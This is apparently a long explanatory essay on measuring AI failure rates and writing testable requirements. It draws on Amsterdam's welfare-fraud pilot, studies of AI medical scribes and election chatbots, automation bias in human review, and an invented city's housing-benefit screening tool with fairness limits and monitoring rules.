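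The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men (an invented figure). A rate 22% higher for women would be just under 15%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city couldn't definitely rule out discrimination.

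In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own biases the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complained that returning to a biased process was also a decision. That is a fair criticism of what the city did next, but a weak argument for keeping Smart Check, which was causing more investigations without choosing cases noticeably better.

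### When the reviewer changes the rate

Amsterdam's city government admitted that its labels were partly subjective, because people could disagree about which applications deserved investigation. Such disagreements can matter a lot with AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements.

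They upheld 618 findings, some of them alarming, in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, and one recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible.

The researchers then had a sample of 115 notes reviewed again under different standards:

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
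|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to refute whatever it defensibly could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Harsher model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

(The "harsher" model is the one that refutes more of the proposed errors, so it is kinder to the scribes.)

The notes were identical each time. Under a contract that allowed errors in at most 30% of notes, the scribes would pass by the first standard and fail by the other two. Fox and colleagues don't treat any of these figures as the true rate. The ranking of the products also depended on the standard, as two of the three scribes changed places under the lenient instruction. A hospital that buys the scribe with the lower advertised error rate may be choosing the vendor whose reviewer applied a more lenient standard.

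The rate could also differ in a real clinic. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and some of their notes contained invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with a failure from 31% to 25%. A scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid many of them, though the study didn't test what happens when the record and the conversation conflict.

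### Getting the same question right every time

A language model can answer a question correctly in a test and get it wrong the next day, because its output varies from one run to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The study put each question to each of 18 models six times, and estimated how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on each of four tries.

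The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a group had to be right. A model that is 97% accurate and makes independent errors would get 16 in a row right 61% of the time (0.97^16). The measured figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

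A deployer can catch an intermittent error by running a model several times and comparing its answers, but this won't catch an error the model makes every time.

These percentages don't predict error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People answered only 91% of the original versions correctly. But the gap between results from one try and from 16 is a good reason to distrust a test that asks each question only once.

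The measured rate also depends on the model's settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the 16-answer measure at high reasoning effort and 63.1% at low effort. A deployer that lowers the effort to save money can't rely on a rate the provider measured at high effort.

### Chatbots that answer voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on questions about voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven services with questions from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for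 Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the method. It told NPR in November that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October rate may have been out of date by polling day.

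Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives the same warning about its own test, which accessed five of its six models through developer interfaces. The nonprofit's reply is good if it asked the same questions on both interfaces in the same period, and publishing the paired answers would settle the matter.

de la Fuente and colleagues found a higher rate in June, with flaws in 29% of English answers to ordinary voter questions. More than half of those flawed answers were correct but left out something a voter needed to know. About 12% of all the answers were outdated or inaccurate. The team had deliberately chosen ten states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely than in the country as a whole. In Spanish, the outdated or inaccurate share rose to 18%, so an English test would have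 understated the risk to Spanish speakers.

The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

Demand also rises when errors are hardest to correct. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, or more than 50,000 in every million. If 1% of those conversations gave the wrong poll closing time, 500 people could turn up too late to vote for every million US conversations that day, and a correction the next morning would not help them.

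### How much human review catches

Human review, which providers often cite when a failure rate is questioned, helps only to the extent that reviewers catch errors, and a wrong suggestion can pull them towards the wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, and very experienced ones 45%.

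Suppose the software is wrong about 50 scans in 1,000. If a hospital expects its readers to judge 80% of those 50 correctly, it will plan for 10 errors to get through. If its readers are inexperienced and do as badly as those in the experiment, 40 errors will get through.

Training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI worked on written cases with advice from a language model. Those who got sound advice throughout scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who got deliberately wrong advice in half of the cases scored about 73%.

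Reviewers of AI scribe notes may miss even more. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by a scribe vendor in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. But some of its flags were probably debatable. In another study, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only slightly better than weak.

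Clinicians can also be too willing to accept a flag. When Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples of possible errors, one judged 29 of 30 to be genuine and the other judged all 16 to be genuine. The samples included 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected. The results don't show whether nearly all of the flags were right or whether clinicians tend to confirm an error when asked to.

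Human review can still be useful. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it, and the trial measured how they and the software performed together, which is what a hospital needs to know. By contrast, some police officers acted on face matches without enough corroboration, which a failure rate for the software alone would not have revealed.

It also helps to give people the checks they are good at. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people did best on questions about pictures, where the models were weakest, and worst on mathematical and logical questions, where the models were strong. People are therefore probably better at catching a miscount of objects in a picture than an error in a long calculation.

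### Whether staged release can correct the estimate

Developers can fairly reply that an early estimate doesn't have to be right if somebody corrects it before it does much harm. They can release a system to a few users, compare its failure rate with the test result, and expand only if the two agree. In Amsterdam's pilot, for example, a few months of use revealed how the corrected model would behave, which years of preparation had not. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring of chatbots, partly so that the public can have a say in how they affect politics.

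But monitoring finds only the errors that somebody looks for. To estimate how many cases its model misses, a welfare office also has to investigate a random sample of the applications the model didn't flag. This puts more innocent people under investigation, a burden the office is trying to reduce.

A pilot can also be too small. If 7% of 1,600 applications deserve investigation, there are 112 true cases. Suppose these are split evenly between men and women, and the model misses about 30% of them. Even if the city eventually found every case, the margin of error on the difference in miss rates between the sexes would be about 17 percentage points, so the city could easily overlook a 10-point gap.

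A measured failure rate may also stop applying if the software changes without notice. Fox and colleagues received no version number for any of the three scribes, so a clinic using one might not know that last month's error rate came from a different version.

Monitoring is enough if the first stage includes enough cases from every group to reveal an increase in errors that would change the decision to use the system. The people monitoring it also need a way to establish the right answer without relying on the system, and somebody needs the power to stop it, as Groot Wassink did. Errors in the first stage have to be recoverable, like a mistake in a note that a doctor can correct the next day. Monitoring is therefore not enough when an error could make someone miss a vote.

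A handful of famous cases can't show whether staged release works in general. Researchers would need to follow a large number of deployments, including uneventful ones, and record the failure rate each provider predicted, the rate in use by the same measure, how long monitoring took to find any difference, and how many people the errors had harmed by then. If most large differences were found in the first stage, regulators could accept rougher estimates before release for uses where mistakes are reversible. The case for requiring better evidence before release would be much stronger if these differences were usually found only after full release.

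## How the judgement becomes a written requirement and a trained model

Suppose a city wants software to choose which housing benefit claims its staff should review. It handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 5,000 contain a serious overpayment. The other 95,000 count as correct. Staff have time for 3,000 reviews. At present they pick the claims themselves, and 1,200 of their reviews find an overpayment. They therefore catch 24% of overpayments and needlessly review 1,800 people, or 1.9% of those with a correct claim. (The city and its figures are invented.)

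The city wants to improve on both numbers. Before anyone trains a model, the city has to decide which failures matter, write down its limits and work out how to test them.

### Listing the failures

In a failure mode analysis, the team lists each way the system can go wrong, whom it would harm, how badly, and how often it is likely to happen. The counts below assume that the tool finds 40% of overpayments and flags 0.8% of correct claims, and that reviewers uphold 2% of those wrong flags.

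| Failure | Who bears it | Severity | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claim flagged, then cleared | Claimant, who has to produce documents | Moderate | 745 |
| Correct claim flagged, and payment wrongly stopped | Claimant, who may fall behind on rent | Very high | 15 |
| Overpayment missed | Taxpayers, and a claimant who may have to repay a larger debt later | Moderate | 3,000 |
| Claim the software cannot read | Claimant, if payment has to wait | Moderate | 500 |

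The worst failure is also the rarest. The cheapest remedy is for the city to keep paying until a second officer confirms the overpayment, which requires no change to the model.

Annual counts also don't show whether the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly. If wrong flags were random, only about six people would be wrongly flagged two years in a row. If the tool reacts to something lasting, such as an irregular income, it could flag most of the same 760 people every year. The city could prevent this by barring a second review for the same reason within two years.

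Practitioners seem to want this kind of analysis. In *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems* (2023), Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues cite their survey of 29 people working on AI projects, who wanted to know how to specify sources of error in requirements. The researchers had found no mention of this need in the research literature they reviewed.

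### Writing the requirement

A vague requirement might read, "The tool shall select claims accurately and treat all claimants fairly." Published examples can be just as vague. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, criticise one requiring that loan applicants be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Read literally, this rule might stop a lender from considering an applicant's income.

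A testable version is longer:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Metrics | False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) and recall (share of serious overpayments flagged) |
| Population | All new and renewed housing benefit claims in the city |
| Overall limits | False positive rate of at most 0.8%, recall of at least 40% |
| Worst-served group | False positive rate of at most 1% in each of eight groups, which the city names in advance by sex, age, disability and need for an interpreter |
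| Confidence level | 95% for false positive rates, 80% for recall |
| Test data | Recent claims that the developer has never seen, one per household; two officers who cannot see the score decide each case |
| Conditions of use | The tool only selects claims for review, and payment continues until a second officer confirms an overpayment |
| Fallback | Staff handle unreadable claims; if the city withdraws the tool, it reviews 800 claims a year at random |
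| Accepted by | The director of benefits, with a date and written reasons |

A tool that just met the overall limits would produce 2,760 reviews, which staff can handle. The group limit is necessary because the overall limit alone would allow the tool to flag 500 (10%) of a group of 5,000 people with correct claims. There is no group limit on misses because the director thinks misses mainly cost taxpayers. Someone who cares more about claimants' debts may disagree, but can see what the director decided.

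The fallback is random selection, which is fair because it gives every group the same rate of needless reviews. But 800 random reviews would find only about 40 overpayments, compared with 2,000 using the tool, and would burden 760 people whose claims are correct, the most the overall limit allows. The director should know this before having to withdraw the tool.

*A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) provides a template with fields for the measurement, target, trade-offs, source and person responsible. In the completed example, a car's lane-detection model must reach an F-score of 99.99999%. The F-score combines precision and recall in a single number, and this target allows about one error for every five million correct detections. Elsewhere the paper gives the same kind of model a target of 99.99%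 accuracy, which is roughly a thousand times looser.

The template has no field for test data or a confidence level. Filling in such fields might have shown how hard the stricter figure is to prove, since it would take about 15 million detections without an error. Three of the five practitioners who commented on the template also found it too slow to complete for every requirement. It makes sense to reserve this much detail for failures that can seriously harm someone.

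### How large the test has to be

By the rule of three, 300 independent correct claims from a group, with no wrong flags, show with 95% confidence that the group's false positive rate is below 1%. If the city wants to allow some wrong flags, it needs more claims:

| Wrong flags allowed | Correct claims needed from the group | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
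| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |
| 22 | 3,150 | 95% |

The smallest test takes the least work, but even a good tool would usually fail it. The city also has to choose a row before testing. If it starts with 300 claims, sees an error and keeps adding claims until the tool passes, its chance of accepting a bad tool will exceed 5%.

A strict limit is hard to test in a small group. If 5,000 people who need an interpreter have correct claims, showing that the tool will bother no more than 50 of them (1%) a year would mean investigating 3,150 of them, which is most of the group. If the limit for this group were 2%, the same tool would have a 95% chance of passing a test with about 530 claims. The director has to decide whether the stricter limit is worth that many more investigations.

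Recall is even harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which claims contain an overpayment. If the true recall were 45%, the city would need about 1,050 overpayments to have a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 40%. Finding that many would mean investigating about 21,000 randomly chosen claims, which would take its reviewers seven years. Lowering both the chance and the confidence level to 80% would reduce this to about 5,500 claims, which would still take nearly two years.

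### Training towards the limits

A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The simplest way to include the city's priorities is to weight the errors. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the developer can minimise

missed overpayments + 4 × wrong flags

This expresses a cost ratio, but it doesn't keep the false positive rate below 0.8%. The developer would have to try different weights until it did.

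Alternatively, the developer can minimise misses subject to a cap on false positives. If every claim gets a single score, the developer sets the lowest threshold that flags no more than 0.8% of correct claims. But a developer who aims for exactly 0.8% will exceed it on new claims about half the time. With 10,000 correct claims to check, a safer target is about 0.65%, because 65 wrong flags in 10,000 put the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate at about 0.8%.

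Group limits need a more elaborate method, such as the one proposed by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Let miss(*Q*) be the share of all claims that contain an overpayment and that model *Q* fails to flag, and let FPR_*g*(*Q*) be its false positive rate in group *g*. The city wants to

minimise miss(*Q*) subject to FPR_*g*(*Q*) ≤ 0.01 for every group *g*

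(The overall cap would be one more constraint of the same kind. The paper's own examples make rates equal across groups, but its general form also covers caps.) The method combines the aim and the limits in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

*L*(*Q*, λ) = miss(*Q*) + Σ_*g* λ_*g* × (FPR_*g*(*Q*) − 0.01), with every λ_*g* ≥ 0

Each λ_*g* is a penalty for exceeding the limit in group *g*. Training works like a game between two players. One chooses the model that minimizes *L*, and the other raises the penalty for each group where the model exceeds the limit. They continue until neither can gain much by changing its choice.

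Once the penalties are fixed, choosing the model is ordinary weighted training. A missed overpayment costs 1, and a wrong flag in group *g* costs λ_*g* / *p_g*, where *p_g* is the share of all training claims that are correct claims from that group. For the people who need an interpreter, *p_g* is 0.05. If their penalty settles at 0.2, a wrong flag in that group costs four times as much as a missed overpayment. (A claim that belongs to several groups incurs all of their penalties.)

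The final penalty also shows the director how many more overpayments the model would catch if the limit were looser. Relaxing this group's limit from 1% to 1.1% would allow five more wrong flags a year and catch about 20 more overpayments. The 1% limit therefore treats one wrong flag in this group as being as bad as about four missed overpayments, and the ratio is probably different for other groups.

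Agarwal and colleagues prove that the limits hold approximately on new claims from the same population. The margin of error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant cases, so a group with 100 correct claims in the training data has a margin ten times as wide as one with 10,000. There is no such guarantee if the limits contradict each other.

The method is also awkward for a benefits office because it produces a mixture of models and draws one at random for each decision, so two identical claims can get different results. The researchers offer a way to find a single model, with some loss of accuracy or compliance, but the search becomes impractical with more than a few groups. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, which would suit a tool that could pay a claim, request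 a document or open a review.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the threshold for each group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 1.8% of people who need an interpreter and far fewer of everyone else. The city could raise the threshold for that group until its rate fell to 1%. This is quick, but the software needs to know who belongs to the group whenever it scores a claim, whereas constrained training needs that information only during training. Separate thresholds may also be illegal.

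Hardt and colleagues mainly aim for equalised odds, where groups have the same false positive rate and recall. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms that adjusting a model after training can always achieve this, although a model that flags nobody would also achieve it.

Requiring both rates to be equal can lead to absurd results. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 1% of correct claims in two groups, but finds 50% of overpayments in the first and 30% in the second. If the tool gives only a yes or no and the city leaves the second group's results alone, it can equalise recall by ignoring 40% of the flags in the first group. That also lowers the first group's false positive rate, so the city would have to raise it again by reviewing a random 0.4% of the people the tool had cleared. A cap on the false positive rate avoids this, as does the weaker criterion of equal opportunity, which equalises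 only recall.

The theory behind the adjustment assumes that the developer knows the true error rates. Hardt and colleagues ignore the error from estimating them on a limited sample, as does *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), which examines what happens when group labels are wrong. In tests on four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that adjusted thresholds left no statistically significant gap on new cases, though the results were sometimes less accurate than those of their own method.

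Those new cases were a random quarter of each dataset, which is the easiest kind of new data for a model to handle. A recession or a redesigned application form could change the error rates of a tool trained by any of these methods. The city therefore needs the acceptance test on recent claims, whichever training method the developer used, and it has to keep measuring the error rates afterwards.

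### Monitoring and withdrawal

A monitoring trigger has to distinguish a real problem from chance variation. In the group of 5,000, a false positive rate of 1% means 50 wrong flags a year, or about four a month. If the true rate is a safe 0.5%, a trigger set at five wrong flags a month would go off at least once in about half of all years. A trigger set at 13 a quarter would go off falsely in only about 5% of years. If the rate rose to 2%, the quarterly trigger would go off in the first full quarter more than 99% of the time.

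The city could write its rules like this:

- If any group reaches its quarterly trigger, the city stops using the tool for that group until it has found the cause.
- If the overall false positive rate is clearly above 0.8%, it withdraws the tool and uses the fallback.
- If the provider changes the software, or the city changes the benefit rules or the application form, the tool has to pass the acceptance test again.
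- If another department wants to use the tool, it writes its own requirement.

A named manager should be able to stop the tool without asking the provider. The city should also investigate every wrongly stopped payment, because waiting for enough cases to calculate a reliable error rate would leave people without money for rent.

Monitoring misses is much more intrusive. If the city investigated 1,000 unflagged claims a year at random, it would find about 31 overpayments, and from these it could estimate recall only as between about 32% and 49%. It would also investigate 969 people with correct claims, more than the 760 whom the tool wrongly flags. A better plan is to check the sampled claims first against records the city already holds and contact only the people whose records don't match.

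### When no model meets the limits

Some conflicts between requirements are visible before training. Under the overall limits, about 72% of reviews will find an overpayment. If a councillor also wants 80% of reviews to find one, a tool that finds 2,000 overpayments can make at most 500 wrong flags, which requires a false positive rate of 0.53% or less. The team should do this arithmetic before promising to meet both the overall limits and the 80% target.

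Other conflicts appear only in testing. Suppose the best model finds 42% of overpayments and wrongly flags 0.7% of correct claims overall, but 1.8% of those from people who need an interpreter. Raising the threshold for everyone until that group's rate is 1% reduces recall to 33%. No available model then meets every limit, and the city has several options:

- **Narrow the use.** The city can leave the group's claims out and review a few of them at random. This protects the group from the tool's errors but finds fewer of its overpayments.
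- **Abstain more.** The tool can pass doubtful claims to a clerk, who checks existing records before anyone contacts the claimant. This takes staff time, and the clerk will make mistakes too.
- **Collect better data.** If the wrong flags come from a badly translated question about income, correcting the form could remove the cause.
- **Do not deploy.** Staff would go on finding 900 fewer overpayments a year than the tool would, and needlessly reviewing about 1,100 more people.

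In this case, the city should probably use the tool for everyone else while it corrects the form. If the cause were unknown, or if the tool failed in most groups, it would be better not to deploy it. The director could instead raise the group's limit to 2%, but should sign a new version of the requirement and explain the change, so that the limit isn't just whatever the developer managed to achieve.

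*Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026) describes how a British team went through much of this process while designing software to help a law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse. After interviewing 11 investigators, the team used goal modelling, which breaks broad aims into smaller ones until one person or program can be responsible for each. They formulated 557 goals and kept 30 for the prototype. They assigned 15 of these to machine-learning models, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators.

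The team wrote numerical limits for the models, such as a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85. It prioritised recall because it considered missing a suspect riskier than a false alarm. One of the models it reports on had a recall of 0.78, which would fail the example limit. Another, trained with only 72 labelled examples, had perfect recall but a precision of 0.62. A different type of model also had perfect recall and raised the precision to 0.83. But even if all 72 examples had been test cases, the true miss rate could have been about 4%.

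When a model fell short, the team relabelled data, revised the goal or gave the task to other software or a person. For example, long passages of text made learning difficult, and splitting them into smaller units helped. The team was less exact about bias, treating fairness as a soft goal (one without a strict pass mark) and relying on investigators to notice unfair predictions. That is a weak safeguard, and the Court of Appeal rejected a similar one in *Bridges*.

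### Who sets the targets in practice

Technical staff seem to make many of these decisions. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on projects in 23 countries. Nine said technical and domain experts interpret fairness requirements, and only four mentioned management. Ten reported no official documentation of such requirements. Teams often prioritised deadlines and model performance over fairness. One participant at first thought a model was fair "if accuracy is greater than 80%".

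Most of the participants were AI researchers and engineers, who may not see what managers decide, so the study probably understates management's role. The lack of documentation is more informative, because engineers cannot build to a written limit they have never seen. The problem also appeared earlier at a large company, the Dutch bank ING. *Multi-Level Fairness Framework* (Sethia, 2021) drew on nine interviews about three models there and found that people needed help to specify what fairness meant for a model.

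Makers of language-model products often start without numbers. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in early 2025, and 12 described starting with informal "vibe checks". Informal testing is a good way to discover types of failure, but it can't establish that the failure rate is low. Someone who tries 20 prompts and sees no errors still can't rule out a failure rate of 14%.

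One participant's team reported an F-score because colleagues found a single number easier to understand. A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F-score as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, so the city could not tell from the F-score whether its tool more often wrongly flagged honest claimants or missed overpayments. Another participant worked much more like the invented city, starting with outcomes to prevent, turning them into requirements and linking every test to a requirement, so the team knew which requirement the product had not met when a test failed.

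Large companies have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of teams at Microsoft with 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. None of this research shows whether teams with written limits harm fewer people than teams without them.

The prompt may be part of the specification for a language model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes how developers leave essential requirements out of prompts, so that several inconsistent behaviours all comply. If the city asked a language model to flag claims with "missing evidence", the model might flag a late payslip on one run and accept it on the next. The city should define missing evidence in the prompt, run each test claim several times, and count a correct claim as wrongly flagged if the model flags it on any run.
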